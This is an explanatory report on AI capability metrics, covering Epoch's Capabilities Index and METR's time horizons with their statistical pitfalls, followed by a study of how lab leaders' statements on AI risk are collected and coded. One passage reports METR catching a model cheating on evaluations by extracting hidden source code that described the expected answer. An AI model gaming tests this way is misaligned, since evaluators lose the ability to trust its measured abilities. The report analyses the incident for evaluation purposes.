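The method's boldest assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues admit that this is false but defend it as the simplest thing to try. The predictions work reasonably well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but the errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests work on software repositories, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted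 on GeoBench. If a company concentrates on programming, the ECI will understate its models' programming ability.

Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its authors work there. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product and links to its code, so outsiders can check the calculation.

### Why old scores move

In the example above, suppose someone finds a fault in the old model's test run and raises its score on the middle benchmark from 20% to 30%. The middle benchmark now looks easier, so the new model's lead over the old one drops from 1.39 units to 0.85, although nobody has retested the new model. Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, so any new result can shift scores that seem unrelated to it.

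Such shifts are usually small. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in the index, ProPakistani reported its score as 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. A later Epoch AI table lists them at 162.5 and 161.7. The index has also grown from nearly 40 benchmarks at launch to 59. ECI scores copied in June and September may come from different fits, in which case part of the difference between them is due to refitting.

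Epoch fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Neither score has an error bar because Epoch chose both values, but the two models' abilities are still uncertain. If new results made GPT-5 look weaker, its score would stay at 150 and the scores of the models around it would shift instead.

The original paper used a least-squares fit, but Epoch now uses a Bayesian one, which gives each model a range of plausible scores. The 90% range is 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. ProPakistani reported a change of leader, but the lead is less than a point, much smaller than the width of either range.

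Epoch also calculates separate ECI scores for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the calculation scales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so similar growth in the two scores over the years doesn't show that AI is improving equally fast in both fields.

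### Human working time as a yardstick

An ECI of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. METR chose a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of computer tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take people seconds, and a few take more than a day.

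The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits this curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and METR estimates h and β separately for each model. The curve has the same shape as Epoch's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. To find the 80% horizon, METR sets the chance to 80% and solves for t, which gives h × (1/4)^(1/β).

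A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon works out at about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. The 80% horizon is the relevant one for an employer who needs a model to succeed four times out of five. The same curve gives Opus 4.6 a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour task, about the length of METR's longest tasks.

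*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, offers a simple explanation for the gap. If a model had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, its success rate would halve each time the task got longer by a fixed amount. Its 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon. A constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at nearly four hours, which doesn't fit METR's curve for this model.

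A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans 12 hours, though people often read it as the time a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the chart, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

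### Time Horizon 1.1 and the choice of starting date

METR (2026) revised the series in January under the name Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. It also moved to Inspect, the testing program Epoch uses, though this made much less difference than the new tasks did. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the original series.

| Model | Original horizon (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
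|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimated time horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, although the models themselves had not changed. This made the trend steeper, and the doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties, and considers the new set better overall.

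Two rows of this table are enough to calculate a doubling time. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, 273 days later. The horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, a factor of 5.33. That is 2.42 doublings (2^2.42 ≈ 5.33) in 273 days, or one every 113 days.

The calculated doubling time depends on the starting point. From GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, to Opus 4.5, it is 188 days, so a chart that began that August would seem to show a slowdown. METR fits a line through all the record-setting models in a period, which is much safer than joining two points, but its result still depends on where the period begins. The last column of the next table extends each rate from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work.

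| Starting point | Doubling time | Growth per year | Date for a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's fit since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| METR's fit since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 113 days | 9.4 times | June 2027 |
| METR's fit since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The fit since 2019 covers the longest period, but it uses the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. The fit since 2024 best describes recent progress if the pace changed that year, but it covers the fewest models and relies most heavily on the longest tasks, which have the least data. The starting date is the most important choice in calculating a doubling time, and headlines that omit it are incomplete.

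### Too few long tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR has human completion times for only five of them and relies on estimates for the other 26. Alexander Barry, who analysed the uncertainties for METR in March 2026, found that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. He also pointed out that when estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which would push up the horizons of the best models. One correction for this noise cut Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 36%, to about 7 hours 40 minutes, with METR's usual curve, but by only 6% with a curve that had the same slope for every model. Barry put little weight on the exact figure and couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

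Barry's analysis followed the discovery that METR's fitting program had penalized steep curves, which made every model's curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so its horizon comes out too high. METR corrected this on 3 March, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. The January tables above predate the correction.

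The curve can also behave oddly when nobody has made a mistake. Barry altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its record was now strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The formula assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so a few such failures make the whole curve shallower, and it reaches 50% at a longer task length. With those failures removed, the curve fell more steeply and reached 50% earlier. The 80% horizon, which depends more on reliability, nearly doubled to over two hours.

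When Barry left out the roughly 15% of tasks that METR had made public, Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, five machine-learning research problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry saw no sign that the model had memorised them. He attributed the drop to how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

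By June the problem had worsened, and METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

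The 11.3-hour figure is the right one to compare with those of earlier models, because METR scored them by the same rule. It could be too low, though, because a model that cheats on a task may also have been able to do it honestly. The ECI, which draws on many other tests, scores GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, between one and two points below Claude Fable 5. This supports METR's judgement, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

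METR's chart has carried a warning since 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The same update added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) describes the chart as having ended with that entry. The chart also lacked horizons for some models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and METR asks readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models.

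### Critics of the time horizon

The small number of tasks had drawn criticism before METR's own analysis. *How to game the METR plot*, posted on LessWrong in December 2025 by the user shash42, pointed out that the leading models of that year had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could substantially raise its models' horizons, perhaps unintentionally, by training them on similar work. The post also suggested that the horizon might add little information beyond the percentage of tasks solved.

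METR's researchers have largely accepted the criticism about the small number of tasks. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a critique by someone who wrote some of the tasks, a researcher who co-wrote the paper replied that the team had made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. Good tasks are expensive, and measuring a time horizon takes more data than a simpler measure. Barry's test without the public tasks only partly answers the worry about gaming, because developers could still train on the topics of the private ones.

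Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, replied more fully in a January note for METR (2026). He wrote that readers overstated the precision of the measurements. The original interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He saw little point in asking whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

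Kwa defended the slope of the long-run trend. The tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, so even large errors in individual times barely change the doubling time. For example, whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds makes little difference to a line that rises from seconds to hours. This argument supports the seven-month doubling since 2019 well, but the faster doubling since 2024 less well. Kwa passed on a colleague's warning that systematic errors in the lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

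He also listed limits on how far a horizon applies outside the test. METR had found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. OpenAI had found no correlation between the price of freelance software jobs and models' success on them. Price ought to reflect working time, and Kwa could not explain the result. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic marking. They require no prior knowledge of a project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for an employee who already knows the code.

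Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They let that amount vary with task length and tested the result on task families they had left out of the fit. Their estimates beat METR's approach on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy they used, though the differences for individual models were mostly too small to be certain.

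The bend is between two and 30 minutes, a range in which longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The bend mostly affects models from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the new and old curves are nearly the same, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

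The researchers also calculated a plain ability score for each model, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of the exact length of task a model can handle. They also warn that the relationship could bend again for tasks longer than today's, and that nobody will know until such tasks exist.

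### Version breaks

METR published its old and new estimates side by side, so readers could see the effect of the revision. Scores quoted in news stories or shown in screenshots seldom come with such a comparison. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points on version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index and 53 on version 4.3, although the model had not lost any ability. A competitor that scored 57 on version 4.3 would be ahead of Astra, but anyone who remembered the 61 would think it was behind.

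Breaks of this kind are hard to avoid when a company decides how much each test counts. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each capability in its profession-specific indexes by how often it appears in the real work of the field. That makes sense, but a new estimate of how lawyers spend their time would change every model's score on the legal index. Epoch uses a statistical fit to determine how much each benchmark matters, so a new test shifts the scores gradually. However, the change is easier to miss because a refit does not come with a conspicuous new version number.

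A chart should mark where scores come from different versions, just as it should mark a change of harness or benchmark. METR's trend since 2019 combines two versions because retesting GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required significant changes to the software around them. Its chart marks those three points differently and identifies them in the caption as old estimates.

### Axes, error bars and the line into the future

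METR's time horizons look very different on linear and logarithmic axes. On a linear axis tall enough to show Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, GPT-4's 3.5 minutes reach half of one percent of the height, so several years of progress look like a flat line followed by a steep rise. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same space, the same points form a roughly straight line. The logarithmic version is better for judging whether the pace has changed, because on a linear axis even a steady doubling appears to rise sharply near the end of the chart, whatever date that is.

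Logarithmic axes also make large errors look small. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 30% lower, its point would move down by only about 7% of the vertical distance between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. That difference matters a great deal to a reader who wants to know whether a model can do a full day's work.

The ECI and METR's time horizons show nearly the same trend, although the ECI rises in a straight line and the horizons grow exponentially. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that five ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon when the index came out. In Epoch's table, the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At five points per doubling, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. METR's fit since 2023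 gives a doubling time of 131 days.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's horizons are one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI. The agreement also means that neither chart's shape can show whether AI is improving steadily or explosively. That depends on whether what matters, such as economic value or danger, grows with ECI points or with hours of human work, which neither chart measures.

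METR produces its error bars by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the models' attempts at them. The bars therefore reflect the luck of which tasks are in the suite, but not errors in the human times or in the choice of curve. The difference between two models is also more certain than the overlap of their bars suggests, because all the models face mostly the same tasks and an unusually easy set would raise all their horizons together.

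Many charts draw a line only through models that set a record when they came out. Between September 2024 and June 2026, Epoch's table marks 13 record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are not among them, though both came within two points of the record. A record-only line shows clearly how far the best available model has advanced. But it can never go down, and it tends to pick out models whose high scores were partly luck. It also hides how many companies are close behind the leader.

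Epoch draws a separate line for models without extended reasoning, whose scores rose by only 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. This difference is strong evidence that reasoning models changed the pace. A single line through every record would show a bend in late 2024 but would not suggest its cause.

Extending a trend line into the future adds assumptions that its error band may not cover. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, estimates when models would reach horizons of a working week, month and year if METR's trend continued. It excludes models with horizons above 16 hours, in line with METR's warning, and resamples the rest 10,000 times to produce a range of dates. According to the paper, this range reflects only which models are in the sample and leaves out the uncertainty in METR's tasks. A reader who saw only the shaded band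 could easily mistake it for the full range of possible dates.

The shape of the curve beyond the data matters even more. METR's researchers found that steady doubling fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Kwa nevertheless thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, since an AI that could do everything people can would have no upper limit on its horizon. He cites a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project in which one number controls how much easier each successive doubling becomes. There is little evidence about that number, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

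## Collections and studies of what lab leaders have said

Anyone who records company leaders' views on AI risk has to decide which of their words to keep. Campaigners and journalists pick out quotations. Archivists try to log every interview and essay by date, and other projects summarize each person's views as a profile of coded answers. Researchers have also started to code whole bodies of text, so that the results depend less on which remarks someone noticed.

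### Quotation lists

The campaign group ControlAI keeps a long page of quotations from industry leaders, scientists, philosophers and officials, each with a date and a link. Sam Altman and Elon Musk have eight entries each, all about danger or the approach of superintelligence. The sections on industry and technology leaders contain nothing from Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta or Jensen Huang of Nvidia, although all three have spoken about the subject.

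The Obsolete newsletter's compilation includes remarks by Big Tech's leaders, whose views its author, the journalist Garrison Lovely, thought had received too little coverage. Lovely often prints the interviewer's question, which affects how the answer reads. In February 2023, CBS asked Microsoft's Satya Nadella whether AI might end humanity, and he answered that runaway AI would be a real problem if it happened. That June, WIRED asked him whether superintelligence was coming, and he said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". A list that quoted only one of these answers would make him seem either worried or optimistic.

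Jeff Bezos is a similar case. The hopeful remark Lovely quotes comes from a December 2023 podcast. ControlAI's only Bezos entry, from the same month and probably the same interview, is a passage on how specialised AI "could be very bad for humanity".

Trimming can also change what a number means. ControlAI's entry for Dario Amodei in October 2023 gives a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. In Lovely's longer version, Amodei explains that the figure combines faults in the model itself, misuse by people or governments, conflict that AI provokes, and society's failure to cope. Readers could easily mistake it for his probability of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* set a later Amodei estimate, a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", beside Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction, although the two estimates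 are for different outcomes.

AI Impacts' page includes sceptics such as Yann LeCun as well as people who are worried, and often cites the exact page of a book. It still carries an early-draft warning, and nobody has edited it since March 2024. It lists both Altman and Amodei as signatories of the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) conflicts with this, as it found that 18 of 19 leading executives and investors had not signed. Altman and Amodei are both among the 19, so by that count at most one of them signed. Both claims can be checked against the letter's verified signatures.

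*AI labs' statements on governance*, a collection on the EA Forum, is one of the few lists that give readers an idea of what is missing. In August 2023 its compiler believed that it had every relevant blog post from the three laboratories it covered but probably lacked a couple of speeches and interviews. The compiler stopped maintaining it in June 2024 and directed readers to a successor.

### Archives and coded profiles

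An archive can be less selective by including dull items as well as alarming ones. Frontier Voices' *What the people building frontier AI actually said* is the front page of an archive that covers people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including some who have since left to found their own companies. It includes interviews, essays, testimony, podcasts and social-media posts. Readers can filter the items by person, source type, topic or year, compare two people's views, or type a question and get an answer with links.

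However, readers first see a summary in the archive's words. In one from February 2026, Amodei claims that "we are near the end of exponential AI progress". He probably meant that exponential progress would soon lead to human-level AI, since other summaries from the same month have him describing an exponential trajectory and expecting human-level AI within a year or two. But the wording sounds like a forecast of a slowdown. A paraphrase is fine for finding an interview, but it shouldn't go into a record of someone's beliefs until a person has checked it against the recording.

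Counting entries would be misleading too. Frontier Voices lists 41 for February 2026, but three of the summaries repeat Amodei's line that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's demands, because several outlets covered it. The archive also adds its own opinions. Its page on regulation concludes that every leader wants rules against the risks that alarm him or her most, while keeping the freedom to build. No leader said this, though it may well be right.

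Coded profiles replace leaders' words with categories. Mapping AI's *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* introduces a project, still in a test version in 2026, that aims to cover laboratories, legislators, investors, unions and campaigners. Its sample profile of Amodei lists his regulatory stance as moderate, his timeline for AGI as two to three years and his view of the risk as "potentially catastrophic". A separate field records how openly he has stated his position, which the profile classes as explicit, in speeches, testimony and writing. That field is the design's best feature because it lets readers distinguish a declared position from an inferred one.

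The scores are harder to interpret. Anyone who knows the field can submit an entry, and the team reviews submissions by hand and uses AI to help fill gaps. Mapping AI then calculates a weighted average in which people's submissions about themselves count for more. If a self-submission counted double, someone who rated himself 2 on a five-point scale of concern, and whom one observer rated 5, would score 3, which neither of them chose. The extra weight also favours how people want to appear, as happened when NOTUS asked members of Congress to check their labels. A timeline of "2–3 years" is of little use without the date the person gave it, and the sample profile doesn't include one.

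### Sam Altman from 2015 to 2026

Altman has talked publicly about extinction for over a decade, and several collections have recorded what he said. Another useful source is the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), a company-by-company account from the group that organised the pause letter. Together, the collections give a fuller record than any one of them.

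| Date | Occasion | Altman's position | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Personal blog | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | ControlAI, Lovely |
| Mid-2015 | Public remark | AI will "most likely" lead to the end of the world, with great companies in the meantime | ControlAI, Lovely |
| January 2023 | Interview | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" | ControlAI, Lovely, AI Impacts |
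| Mid-May 2023 | Senate testimony | The technology "can go quite wrong"; no mention of extinction | Lovely, AI Impacts |
| 30 May 2023 | Signed statement | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | ControlAI, Future of Life Institute |
| Late 2023 | Interview | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Lovely |
| September 2024 | Essay, *The Intelligence Age* | Changes to jobs are the only risk named | Lovely |
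| December 2024 | New York Times event | AGI will come sooner than most people think and "matter much less" | Lovely |
| June 2025 | Essay, *The Gentle Singularity* | The takeoff has started, but living through it will feel "manageable" | ControlAI, Future of Life Institute |
| October 2025 | Answer to a question | "Yes", superintelligence is still the greatest threat to mankind's existence | ControlAI |
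| March 2026 | Infrastructure summit | AI is becoming a utility like electricity (summary only) | Frontier Voices |

ControlAI's list has no entries between May 2023 and June 2025, the period in which Altman made his three mildest remarks. Lovely's compilation includes all three but stops in December 2024, so it omits Altman's answer of "Yes" in October 2025, and its readers would conclude that he had more or less given up the idea of extinction. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute judged that Altman "appears to have tempered his warnings", citing his June essay but not his October answer. It quotes the reassuring half of the essay, while ControlAI quotes the half about takeoff.

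Many of these remarks are compatible. A person can think superintelligence is the greatest threat to humanity and still expect humanity to survive it. At the New York Times event, Altman added that many safety concerns don't come up when AGI arrives, and that there is a long period between AGI and superintelligence. His 2015 post and his 2025 answer were both about superhuman machines. On this reading, he mostly changed which stage he talked about.

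Altman's remark from mid-2015 is the hardest to reconcile with the others, and its wording is the least certain. Lovely dates it to June and ControlAI to July. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying that AI will "sort of lead to the end of the world". The words "sort of", together with the line about great companies, make the remark sound much more like a joke. A collector with space for only one Altman quotation would be tempted to use this one, but should listen to the recording first.

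The setting also affects what lab leaders say. In mid-May 2023, Altman didn't mention extinction when a senator asked him, under oath, about his worst fears. Two weeks later, he signed a statement solely about the risk of extinction from AI.

Altman may have changed his mind about regulation less than his 2023 and 2025 Senate hearings suggest, though models also advanced a good deal between the two. In 2023 he asked senators for federal licensing and outside audits, and in 2025 he told them that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. But Lovely found that in late 2023 Altman had already said current models needed no heavy regulation, "probably not even for the next couple of generations". A software company's account of a conversation with him in May 2023 had drawn the same distinction between existing and future models. The company deleted its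 post at OpenAI's request, and only archive copies survive.

The most recent entries are journalists' accounts of Altman's position rather than his own words. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described him, Amodei and Demis Hassabis as broadly agreeing on how to regulate frontier AI. On 2 August, after a week of competing industry declarations about open models and slowing down, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as "trying to occupy both sides of the divide". These accounts are useful leads, but a tracker would still need the statements they are based on.

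### Signatures and silence

Signed statements avoid disputes about wording, but leaders who sign them are endorsing someone else's words. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support international means of slowing AI development if the technology starts to advance beyond human control. Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A day earlier, Amodei had proposed mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help China build powerful models. A reader needs both documents to see that Amodei supports preparing for a slowdown but that it is not his main demand.

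Signing a statement can also show that a leader goes further on AI risk than the company's publications. The Future of Life Institute found no discussion of extreme risks in the corporate communications of the Chinese developer Z.ai. But Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

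A leader's silence is harder to record than a statement because most lists have no place for it. Lovely does note that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, appears to have made no public statement on existential risk. For the other co-founder, Larry Page, he relies on hearsay from several people, who describe private conversations in which Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as sentimental.

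Lab leaders may be silent about AI risk for reasons unrelated to their views. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, and the Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to talk to the media without approval. An empty entry for Liang is therefore weak evidence that he is unconcerned. Trackers would be more useful if they recorded whether someone had searched for statements, when, and in which languages.

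### Sincere belief or commercial interest

The argument over motives reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused frontier laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, supported him and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that within a decade at over 10%. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing".

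Under the commercial interpretation, a warning about a product's power also advertises it, and the regulation that lab leaders call for may burden smaller rivals. Lovely's main reply, in *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy*, is based on his finding that most Big Tech chiefs play down the danger. If fear sold software, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia would have strong reason to spread it.

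The dates also support him. Altman's blog post came nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding. ControlAI's list includes a June 2011 statement by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, on the chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI ("Maybe 5%, maybe 50%"), long before DeepMind had a chatbot. It is very hard to believe that they invented the worry to market products that did not yet exist. Early warnings could still have helped a new laboratory attract idealistic staff and donors, so the dates don't rule out self-interest.

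Trends over time are less conclusive. Lovely argued that both Altman and Amodei softened their tone as their companies grew. In November 2024, Amodei declined to name a probability of doom and said that the last thing anyone wanted was to slow economic progress. That softer tone counts against the theory that lab leaders stress danger as marketing, though it fits a wish to reassure investors. But Amodei gave his 25% estimate in September 2025, and in January 2026 he said that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. If commercial interest explains the softer and sharper remarks equally well, the remarks are not evidence of a commercial motive.

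A more specific interest is easier to test. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a clause that would end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI. Lovely quotes a New York Times report from October 2024 that OpenAI's executives saw this clause as a way to get a better deal. Two months later, Altman predicted that AGI would arrive soon and matter less than people expected. A good record would list the clause beside the remark, though the timing doesn't prove that the contract influenced him.

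ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* pairs what lab leaders say with what their companies do. One entry contrasts Amodei's warning of large-scale destruction within one to three years with Anthropic's lobbying. Such pairs can show that a company's conduct is hard to reconcile with its words, but not that the speaker was lying, since a person can fear AI and also think a particular bill is badly written.

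### Coding whole bodies of text

Pérez-Urbina tried to choose texts by a rule instead of picking quotations. He searched for essays, opinion articles, blog posts and book chapters of at least 750 words, published since 2017 by the 19 executives and investors on his list, and found 32. He kept two by each of the seven authors who had engaged most with the subject, including Altman, Amodei and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

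He was looking for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He labelled sentences with codes for aspects of the doctrine, such as promising a utopian future, and for ways of responding to concerns, such as acknowledging a risk, dismissing it or proposing a technical fix. Each code counts for one or two points per 1,000 words, either for the doctrine or against it. He then calculated two scores:

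adherence = points for − points against

balance = the smaller of the two / (points for + points against)

A 2,000-word text with six sentences coded two points for the doctrine and four coded one point scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points per 1,000 words. If its responses to concerns add 2 points for the doctrine, and the text has 5 points against the doctrine, its adherence is 10 − 5 = 5. Its balance is 5/15, or 0.33, on a scale from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one.

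The average text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the texts varied widely. Amodei's remarks at the 2023 AI Safety Summit were strongly against it, while the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto of the same year was almost entirely for it. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a technical remedy; Andreessen acknowledged none in his manifesto. This matters to anyone who uses quotation lists, because a list can easily include the acknowledgement and omit the reassurance that followed.

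Adherence does not measure how worried someone is. Proposing a technical remedy earns two points for the doctrine, so an author who is very worried about AI and wants more research on controlling it gains points as a believer in technology. Pérez-Urbina also worked alone and reports no check by a second coder.

Pérez-Urbina's evidence of change over time is weak as well. Adherence rose between the first and second text for five of the seven authors, but if each were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more would rise about 23% of the time. Altman's two texts are a newspaper article from July 2024 and a personal essay from that September. Pérez-Urbina cautions that such differences may come from the audience and the occasion rather than from a change of conviction.

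Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied what a company published rather than what its leader said. They collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 180 publications, from December 2015 to July 2025, and counted words related to 75 concepts. Sixteen of the articles (3.8%) used "ethics" or a related word, compared with 31 of the publications (17.2%). In 2024 the website articles contained 687 mentions of safety, 386 of risk and seven of ethics.

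The contrast between safety and ethics is too large to be an accident of counting, but smaller changes are harder to interpret. The yearly figures are raw totals, so they rise when OpenAI publishes more. The 2025 data end in July, which may help explain why mentions of safety seem to halve that year. The meaning of "policy" also changed. The word peaked at 143 mentions in 2017, when it usually meant the rule by which a trained program chooses its next action, while most later mentions are about governance. The researchers found this by examining the phrases around the word. They also read the 16 articles that mentioned ethics and found that 11 used the word only once.

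Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in "ethics washing", which means using moral language to improve its reputation without accepting any constraint. A word count can't support that on its own, because how often a company uses the word "ethics" doesn't show whether it restricts its products. The count does add context to the Altman series. In the year when safety came up most often on OpenAI's website, its chief executive published an essay in which the only danger he named was disruption to jobs. A tracker that treats a company and its head as one speaker would miss this difference.

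*Why They Disagree* (2025) examines the reasons for disagreement, which the previous two studies do not. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

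The researchers then matched optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones by different speakers, forming 9,182 pairs, and used the models to classify whether one person could hold both. For the 82% of pairs classified as incompatible, they used the models to identify the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if everything else were settled. Claims about causes made up 40% of the root disagreements and forecasts 26%. Claims about current facts made up only 19%, although they were 39% of the premises.

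LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually, with good AI systems countering bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks a single failure could be irreversible. A list of quotations would show LeCun calling the danger overstated and Yampolskiy calling control impossible, but not that they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a mistake.

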